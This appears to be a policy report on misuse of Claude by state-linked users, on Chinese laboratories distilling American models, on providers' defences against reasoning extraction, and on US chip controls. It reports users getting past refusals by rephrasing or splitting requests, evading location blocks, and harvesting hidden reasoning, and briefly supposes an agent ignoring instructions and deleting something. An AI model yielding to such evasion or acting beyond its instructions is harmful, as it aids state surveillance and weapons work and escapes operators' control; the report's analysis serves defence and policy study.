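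In its September 2026 review, Anthropic described similar work by Russian and Iranian users of Claude. Users of four accounts had it write articles and broadcast text for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT. Three other accounts belonged to people working for Iranian state propaganda bodies, who had disguised their location to get past the block on Iran. One of the Iranian operations attributed false claims to Western research institutes during the 2026 war with the United States and Israel. Anthropic banned all seven accounts.

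The review also covers hacking, surveillance, weapons and biology. The table shows five of its cases and how far the users got before the company banned them.

| User, as Anthropic identified them | Use of Claude | Scale | What the ban could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian hackers, consistent with the group Midnight Blizzard | Phishing, rebuilding malware that antivirus software had detected, sorting stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Theft of email from at least eight organisations and of more than 300,000 national identity records |
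| Two linked units of Iran's domestic security apparatus | Building surveillance software and analysing social media | 16 accounts; 155,216 posts analysed | A tool for harvesting users' identities, already in service |
| Researcher linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science | Software for jamming radar and choosing air-defence targets | About 16 modules in 12 versions; a scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan | The finished software, which also worked with a model on the researcher's own network |
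| Chinese municipal police and state security staff | Daily reports on dissidents, and guidance on whom to control | Three linked operations; 10 private citizens named as targets | Reports already written and a manual for colleagues |
| Platform serving virologists in regions that Anthropic does not supply | Research documents, including work on making a virus more transmissible | Dozens of researchers | The operator was back within days |

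Anthropic made these attributions itself and is more confident in some than in others. It withheld the virologists' country and did not claim that they intended harm. The help users got also varied in value. A weapons group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired one, and returned within hours to ask why it had failed. Much of the propaganda in the report reached almost no real readers, except where state broadcasters distributed it.

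Anthropic concedes that its safeguards were inconsistent. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but refused less reliably when the same person asked for pieces of the work that looked harmless on their own. In one of the Chinese police cases, Claude refused to produce a report on controlling dissent but gave similar guidance after the user rephrased the request.

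### Location blocks compared with detection and bans

A location block takes effect before a user can enter a prompt, and it costs the provider very little. It keeps out casual users and companies that do not want to break a supplier's rules. But a state agency has the motive and the means to get around it. Users in Anthropic's cases disguised their locations, registered under false identities or bought access from unauthorised resellers. The block probably slowed them down and cost them some money. It also applied to students and dissidents in the same countries, who had to face it without a state agency's support.

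Detection depends on what a user does, so it can catch a Russian intelligence officer who appears to be in Ohio, as well as criminals in countries that the provider serves. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated checks and investigators had found breaking its rules on cyber misuse. The drawback is that a user has to do something suspicious first and investigators need time to recognise it, by which point the Russian hackers in the table had already stolen the mail.

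Banned accounts are also easy to replace. After Anthropic banned the virologists' platform in May 2026 and had partners take down its network, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was doing its development work through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Bans are more disruptive when the provider links many accounts to one organisation and closes them together, as Anthropic did with the 16 Iranian accounts.

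Privacy rules also limit detection. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep no record of their questions, and the virologists' platform reached Claude through a service of this kind. Anthropic requires customers who use Fable 5 to let it keep data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that it loses business as a result.

Location checks and detection work better together, because an account that seems to be hiding its location gives investigators a reason to look more closely. Anthropic can now require users to prove their identity if they show signs of reselling access or of being in a country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail to do so. This inconveniences far fewer honest customers than checking everyone would, but it does nothing about accounts that raise no suspicion.

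Some safeguards work without identifying the user. A researcher in an unsupported region spent weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models blocked the subject for all users, so the researcher could use only two weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical. Such safeguards also block legitimate scientists, and a determined user can take the question elsewhere. The virologists' platform automatically sent questions to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

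Providers can also admit only users they have vetted. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that this was the only safe way to offer the most advanced abilities in that field. Checking a hundred organisations is far easier than checking hundreds of millions of people. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. That is encouraging, but it is only one group, and the company would not know about an intruder it had missed. Vetting also excludes small firms and foreign hospitals that could use the model for defence but have nobody to vouch for them.

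Keeping every hostile user out would also deprive providers and governments of information, because people who use a hosted model reveal a good deal about their work. Iranian propagandists told Claude which institutions they worked for, and Anthropic passed information from many of its cases to governments. If hostile users moved to downloaded models, as many could, no provider would see their questions. When users have a good substitute, the main benefit of monitoring them may be early warning rather than denial of access.

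### Why the known cases cannot give a rate of evasion

The evasion rate is the share of people trying to get past a block who succeed. Providers publish neither number needed to calculate it, because they do not know how many users got in unnoticed and cannot count the people who saw the block and gave up.

Suppose a provider finds 50 state-linked users in a year. If it caught half of those who got in, there were 100, and if it caught one in twenty, there were 1,000. The published figure is 50 either way. If the figure rises to 80 the next year, there may have been more of these users, or the provider may have got better at finding them.

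Counting accounts is also an unreliable way to count people. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, while a single account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The 832 banned accounts could therefore represent fewer than 832 people or many more. They also include criminals in countries where Anthropic does business, so the total is weak evidence about country restrictions. The September review covers only the cases Anthropic chose as its most notable and novel.

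For one figure in the review, Anthropic systematically searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversary states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is better evidence than a collection of striking cases, and it suggests that such institutions routinely use Claude despite the restrictions. It is a minimum, because the search could include only activity that Anthropic could link to an institution.

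Providers could get better estimates by letting an independent tester try to open accounts from blocked countries and record how many attempts succeeded and how long the accounts lasted. The results would depend on how well the tester imitated a real intelligence service.

A provider could estimate its total number of state-linked users, including those it has missed, by comparing the results of two separate detection methods. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many turn up in a second. If one method found 40 users, the other found 30, and 12 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. The calculation assumes that being found by one method does not make a user more likely to be found by the other. In practice, careless users would tend to appear on both lists and careful ones on neither, so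 the true number would probably be higher.

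## Copying a model through its answers

A company that distils Claude wants to train its own model on Claude's answers, whereas most of the banned users in Anthropic's September review wanted Claude to do a job for them, such as sorting stolen mail or writing propaganda.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. They usually work in four steps:

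1. They collect a large number of questions about the skill they want, such as fixing bugs in software.
2. They send the questions to the teacher and save the answers.
3. They discard the bad answers, for example by running the code and keeping only the programs that work.
4. They train the student to predict each saved answer, one token at a time. Each step adjusts the student's weights slightly so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable.

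The student never receives the teacher's weights and can differ from the teacher in size and design. In the original 2015 version of the technique, the student also learned the probability the teacher assigned to every other possible next token. Hosted models don't output enough information for that, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so copiers train on the text alone. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the article and worked on the open model Olmo 3, says this kind of training data may be the most useful everyday tool an AI researcher has. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

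A teacher model can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several answers to a question, and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) makes the student more likely to write the kind that the teacher scored well.

The most valuable text is usually the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Suppose a program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an accent. The teacher's final answer may be a single corrected line of code, while its reasoning may list three possible causes, rule out two and check the correction against other names. A student trained on the reasoning sees how to search for a cause, which helps with other bugs, whereas one trained only on the corrected line learns to fix a single bug. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, calls written-out reasoning a prime target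 for this reason. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the 500 real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 per cent, or 43 fewer problems.

A copier that gets only summaries loses some of the benefit, and how much it loses depends on what the student model would have scored without Claude. If it would have scored 50 per cent, the summaries alone supplied 21.8 of the 30.4 points it could have gained, or more than 70 per cent. If it would have scored 68 per cent, they supplied 3.8 of 12.4 points, or less than a third.

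### From a hosted model to a downloadable one

Distillation can give a hosted model's abilities to states that could never open an account with its provider. Suppose an American company refuses North Korean customers. If a Chinese laboratory trains its own model on answers from the company's model and publishes the weights, North Korea can download them.

The student may pick up some of its teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but the copier has no obligation to preserve it. Anthropic alleges in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that Zhipu, now called Z.AI, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. If so, some of the hacking skill in Z.AI's models, which anyone can download, came from companies that try to block hacking requests. A developer can still release a distilled model carefully. Z.AI had security partners test GLM-5.3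 before it published the weights.

The copy is also imperfect. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, conceded in April 2026 that foreign copiers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models. An imperfect copy may still be the best model available to a state without a frontier laboratory.

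### The accusations of February 2026

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. On 23 February Anthropic published a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), saying that three Chinese laboratories had exchanged more than 16 million messages and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

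| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis and image recognition | Data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
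| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Technical data, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 per cent.

The average is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill. Resellers made these patterns harder to spot. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' questions with those of unrelated customers.

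Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copiers evidently value answers from the newest model, and they need continued access because answers from older models become less useful over time.

Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence" and said that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check much of this. The company competes with all three laboratories and used the accusation to defend chip controls. It argued that China's rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and that people were wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls were failing.

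### NSTM-4 and the quarrel over Kimi K3

The White House adopted the accusation on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4, which Kratsios sent to the heads of federal departments. The memorandum describes industrial-scale campaigns, run mainly from China, that use coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The government promised to promote information sharing among American developers, help them detect copying and work with them on ways to hold the copiers responsible (Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026)). The memorandum left the question of penalties for later.

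In July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the administration accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which he said plays "a vital role" in open innovation, and condemned only the covert, large-scale kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

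The dates limit how much of Kimi K3 could have come from Fable. Because of the suspension in June, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Training a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch normally takes months. Unless Moonshot had earlier access through an approved user, Fable's answers could have helped only in the final stage of training, when developers teach the model skills such as coding. That stage can raise test scores considerably. Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

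At least one copier did reach a model of that generation, as the distillation case in Anthropic's September review shows.

OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed a small amount of suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. It had identified 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, and it was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

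This campaign cannot explain Kimi K3's scores, because its busiest days came a week after the model's launch. Whoever ran it was more likely collecting material for a later model. Its 16,000 prompts are also far fewer than February's 16 million exchanges, although prompts that yield hidden reasoning are more useful for copying a model than ordinary ones.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said they lacked any evidence and ignored the facts that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones and that some of them already lead the world. It also accused Washington of applying a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research.

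The ministry's point about timing somewhat weakens the claim about Fable, but it does much less to weaken the February accusations, which concern months of traffic with older models. A world-leading score also does not prove that a model was developed independently, because a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well.

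The ministry did not name the American companies it had in mind. Its counter-charge is plausible, since R1's licence permits distillation. But the charge does not establish a double standard, because Anthropic's terms forbid distillation and the company does not sell Claude in China.

### How much distillation explains

Even if the accusations are entirely true, distillation may account for only a small part of China's progress. Working from Anthropic's own figures in February, Lambert thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team.

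For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and arrived at 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable set of training examples for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. The two companies had therefore collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, if they knew how to use it. Using it well is hard because training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes another model worse, for reasons that researchers have to work out case by case.

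Lambert still would not call distillation a crucial factor, and doubted that anyone could easily express its effect in months of lag. The main reason is reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training the best models. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to make its own attempts at each task and learn from them. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and answers bought from another model cannot replace them.

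Distillation nevertheless saves a laboratory the computing power needed to generate training material. When Claude writes a billion tokens of it for a Chinese laboratory, it runs on chips that Anthropic owns or rents. Lambert calls this a shortcut to more computing power, and notes that accessing a forbidden hosted model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. The saving is only partial because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a student model's abilities also depend on the computing power available to train it.

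Lambert and Anthropic disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that distillation can bring large gains in particular skills, especially ones that a laboratory has not yet learned to teach its models without help. They disagree about how much those gains matter to a model as a whole. The evidence that would settle this is in the training records of Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI, which neither Lambert nor Anthropic has.

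### The defences of autumn 2026

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that new defences had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract from Claude by a factor of 10 to 100, or around 90 to 99 per cent (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). 许 describes three layers of defence.

The first restricts what a customer can do with Claude's hidden reasoning. Under a feature called preserved thinking, the API rejects a request if the customer has altered earlier parts of a conversation in which Claude reasoned. The feature first applied to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where Anthropic had found the most abuse. Starting with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it has applied to every API account that uses the newest models, including accounts at the cloud resellers Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*). On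 several models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it, so a copier whose account is banned can no longer continue with that material from a new account.

In the second layer, an automated classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic says it mistakenly blocks less than 0.1 per cent of innocent requests. On a service with ten million innocent requests a day, that would still mean up to 10,000 blocked by mistake.

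The third layer penalizes repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

These measures burden honest customers. Some developers have to rewrite software that edits earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. They can instead discard the affected reasoning, but Claude then works without it and may write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Customers also pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

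OpenAI described similar defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. The first sign that an AI agent is starting to ignore its instructions is often in its reasoning, and an operator who cannot read it may notice only after the agent has deleted something.

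### Whether the defences slow a copier down

Both companies measured their own success, and only against the attempts they know about. Anthropic cannot count reasoning extracted by methods it has not detected, and it describes its evidence as early.

The difference between the two ends of Anthropic's range also matters a great deal. Suppose a laboratory used to harvest 300 billion tokens, about the middle of Lambert's estimate. A 90 per cent cut would leave it 30 billion, still more than the 20 billion in Olmo 3's set. A 99 per cent cut would leave 3 billion, and the laboratory would have to be far more selective about what it taught its model. The comparison is rough, because Lambert counted whole answers and Anthropic counts only reasoning.

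Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, published two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. They point out that researchers usually test a defence by examining the student immediately after distillation, whereas a real copier would then train it with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, students that had learned from data easily available to ordinary customers improved as much after that further training as students that had learned from the full hidden reasoning. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. They suggest that defences that examine large batches of requests together might work better.

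OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. It trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and those trained on the exact reasoning remained better than those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. But OpenAI used only a small amount of reinforcement learning. A weak start may matter less the longer a student trains afterwards, in which case both findings can be right. Hiding the reasoning would then make copying require more computing power without preventing it, so the defence would be more useful against a laboratory that is short of chips than against one that has plenty.

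The first outside sign that safeguards against distillation were having an effect came on 26 November 2026. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards. Z.AI had hoped to finish training the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, and release it by the end of the year, but the same person said new American limits on rented computing power could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

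This evidence is weak because it comes from one unnamed person, who blamed the safeguards only in part, and because large models are often late. The delay that the safeguards might explain is also short, from November to the end of December at most. In the meantime, on 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times its size.

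Moonshot's record does not yet show any slowdown. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models by less at its release in November than Kimi K3 had in July, even though the first of the new defences had taken effect in between. Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro largely on answers it collected before then, so the models released in the first half of 2027 will be a better test. But if Chinese developers have fallen further behind by that time, it will be hard to separate the effect of the defences from that of the new limits on computing power.

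### What happens if other providers stay open

Anthropic urged other developers, and the platforms that host their models, to build similar defences, because copiers would otherwise move to less protected models. How much they would lose by moving depends on how far the best unprotected model lags behind the best model that is protected. If two companies have equally good models and only one hides its reasoning well, the copier loses almost nothing, but if the best unprotected model is six months behind, the copier has to train on that older model's answers.

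OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra therefore matter to Anthropic almost as much as Anthropic's own tests. OpenAI said the weakness behind the July campaign also existed in other companies' models, and it passed information about the weakness to groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Google has hidden its Gemini models' reasoning too, which Lambert attributes partly to fear of distillation.

Even if every American provider closed this gap, copiers could still learn from one another's models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually see its full reasoning. Once one laboratory trains a skill into a model and publishes the weights, every other laboratory can distil that model without a fraudulent account. A defence that stops nine copiers out of ten may therefore be much less effective than it sounds if the tenth publishes its weights.

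Providers also have weak incentives to stop distillation. A distiller pays for the outputs it copies, so a provider that blocks it loses revenue immediately, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and to the country as a whole. A small provider that needs customers has good reason to ignore distillation. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing.

A developer could end the problem by offering its best models only inside its own products, with no API. Lambert thinks no leading laboratory will risk this soon, because too many customers build on the API. He considers it almost impossible to stop distillation completely and expects more from limits on chips.

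### What the law adds

Existing American law is poorly suited to preventing distillation. Copyright is of little use, because the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author, and nobody at Anthropic wrote Claude's answers. Terms of service forbid the practice but, like Meta's ban on military use, they are hard to enforce in China. Laws against hacking may not apply. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators did not break the company's encryption or get into a database. Trade secret law looks more promising, since it protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Hidden reasoning meets that description better than answers that any customer can read, so the new technical defences may also strengthen a provider's case in court.

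A more specific bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. It was introduced on 15 April 2026, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). It does not appear to have become law by December and, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse when this Congress ends. The administration can already blacklist foreign companies, and in July it threatened to blacklist distillers.

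The government can threaten the company behind the copying with a penalty, whereas Anthropic can only close accounts, which cost the copier little to replace. But the government must first identify the company, and it depends largely on providers' records to do so. A firm that buys answers through resellers can deny knowing where they came from. A public list would also put pressure on officials to show their evidence, and OpenAI has declined to show its own for security reasons.

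The government can also help with detection. Each provider sees only the traffic on its own service, so a copier can avoid notice by spreading its questions over several. The information sharing promised in NSTM-4 addresses this. In a later memorandum, NSPM-11, the president told defence and intelligence officials to develop protection for frontier models with "willing private-sector companies", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Neither memorandum would cover an unwilling provider, and the bill in Congress is aimed at copiers. A minimum standard of protection for every provider of a frontier model would deal directly with the weak incentives, but it would extend to all customers the inconvenience that Anthropic's customers now face.

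In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the US think tank IAPS wants the government to go beyond NSTM-4. It proposes addressing the link between distillation and access to advanced chips, which copiers need to train the student model, and adding specific ways to hold copiers accountable.

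## Chips and rented computing power

Training a large model takes more than a thousand times as many chips as running one copy of it. A chip shortage that makes training very difficult may therefore have little effect on someone who only wants to use a model.

### Running a model and training one

Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five of them are barely enough to hold the model. A standard server has eight, which leaves about 900 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

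In late November 2026, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). At that price, a whole server costs about $1,400 a day. A B300 server sells for up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. An intelligence service can afford to rent or buy one. To stop Russia or Iran from running Kimi K3 at all, chip controls would have to keep every such server out of that country's reach.

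Training is much harder to hide. Both the AI Diffusion Rule and China's October draft set their limits at a training run of 10^26 operations. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a run of that size would take almost 400 years on a single eight-chip server, or about 116 days on 10,000 chips. Renting the 10,000 chips for that long would cost about $200 million at the November price.

Developers need chips for experiments and failed attempts as well as for the final training run. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so they usually sit in one data centre or in a few joined by very fast links. Copies of a finished model don't need these links to one another, so each can run wherever there is a spare server.

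The number of chips needed to use a model grows with the amount of work. Suppose an eight-chip server running Kimi K3 can generate 5,000 tokens a second, and an AI agent working without a break uses 50 a second, so that one server can run 100 agents. A ministry that wanted 100,000 agents would need 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, nearly as many as the training run used. It would also need them for as long as the agents worked, whereas the training run ends after four months.

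Moonshot itself ran into this limit. Demand for Kimi K3 was so heavy that the company suspended new consumer subscriptions within days of the launch, according to *Moonshot reportedly eyes IPO after Kimi K3 success forces cap* (Hsiao, 2026).

### US chip controls since October 2022

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment going to China. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips, just below the limits, for Chinese customers. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules and extended them to those chips.

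Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if it takes delivery elsewhere. BIS repeated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, while officials were examining whether sellers had been supplying Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and on more chip-making tools.

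The US has both tightened and loosened its controls on finished chips. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, and sold almost $18 billion worth there before the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), those H20s had about as much computing power as 220,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports.

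The largest relaxation came on 15 January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and equivalent chips would be refused. BIS began to decide case by case instead. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the shipments of the same product to American users. The buyer must also screen its own customers to stop banned parties from using the chips remotely.

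This policy appears to still be in force as of December 2026, since the summary of the November rule lists no change to it. It is unclear how many H200s China has bought, because Beijing has reportedly discouraged its laboratories from buying them.

The permission does not extend to Blackwell, the newer Nvidia line that includes the B300. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined an earlier idea of selling China a scaled-down Blackwell chip called the B30A, which would have been more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. IFP expected such sales to give Chinese laboratories supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost.

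### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they started with the known allegations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure to allow for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle, and got about 700,000.

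The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 10 and 80 per cent. If it is 80 per cent, investigators have missed one chip for every four they know about, but if it is 10 per cent, they have missed nine for every one.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the known total. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment, but they appear to believe that at least half of the servers went there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not be in China.

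Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap of more than $3 billion in one product is hard to explain by recording errors, even though countries' trade figures often disagree.

An earlier study, CNAS (2025), estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is close, at 169,000, but its grey-market model uses much of CNAS's method and several of its assumptions, so the earlier study gives Epoch's figure less independent support than the close match suggests.

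The smallest case in Epoch AI's list is a college student with six chips. Inspectors are unlikely to find six chips in ordinary luggage, and a few trips carrying that number would supply enough for a server. Smuggling 10,000 chips for a training run requires front companies, forged paperwork and a data centre, all of which leave more evidence.

### Rented chips and the accusation against Moonshot

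Until November 2026, US controls mostly allowed Chinese companies to rent American chips in foreign data centres, because BIS did not treat renting as an export.

Chips rented abroad provide an estimated 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026 and could provide 32 per cent in 2027, according to Institute for Progress figures cited in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

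Estimates of China's computing power are much less certain than they look, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), the main American cloud providers have about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including smuggled and rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. If Chinese companies rented just 5 per cent of the American providers' chips, that would be 800,000, or more than a quarter of ChinaTalk's central figure.

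A second ChinaTalk estimate works backwards from what Chinese companies use chips for. It assumes that 20 per cent of the chips are operating at any moment, and changing that assumption by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 chips.

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using both routes. Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is a Blackwell system built around the B300. Kratsios said this broke US export rules (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded that the solution was to embrace Chinese AI, not ban it. His response addressed the July proposals against Chinese models but did not explain how Moonshot got the servers.

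If Moonshot bought the servers, the seller needed a licence wherever it delivered them, but US rules in July 2026 generally allowed Moonshot to rent time on somebody else's servers in Thailand. A social-media post is weak evidence that Moonshot did either. The accusation is still plausible, because Moonshot trained a very large model while American law barred it from buying the best chips.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

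BIS closed much of the rental route with an interim final rule that took effect immediately. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, the rule narrows the bureau's old position on renting but doesn't entirely abandon it.

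The main provision still controls the movement of chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The rule covers data centres in any location, and BIS will decide applications case by case.

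"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Even if each sustained 10^15 operations a second, they would need more than four years for a training run of 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore far below what frontier training needs, and Garcia Herrero thinks almost any AI data centre will exceed it.

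Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster. An operator also needs a licence if it bought chips for other customers and later reassigns those chips to a Chinese company above the limit. Operators that already served such companies before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

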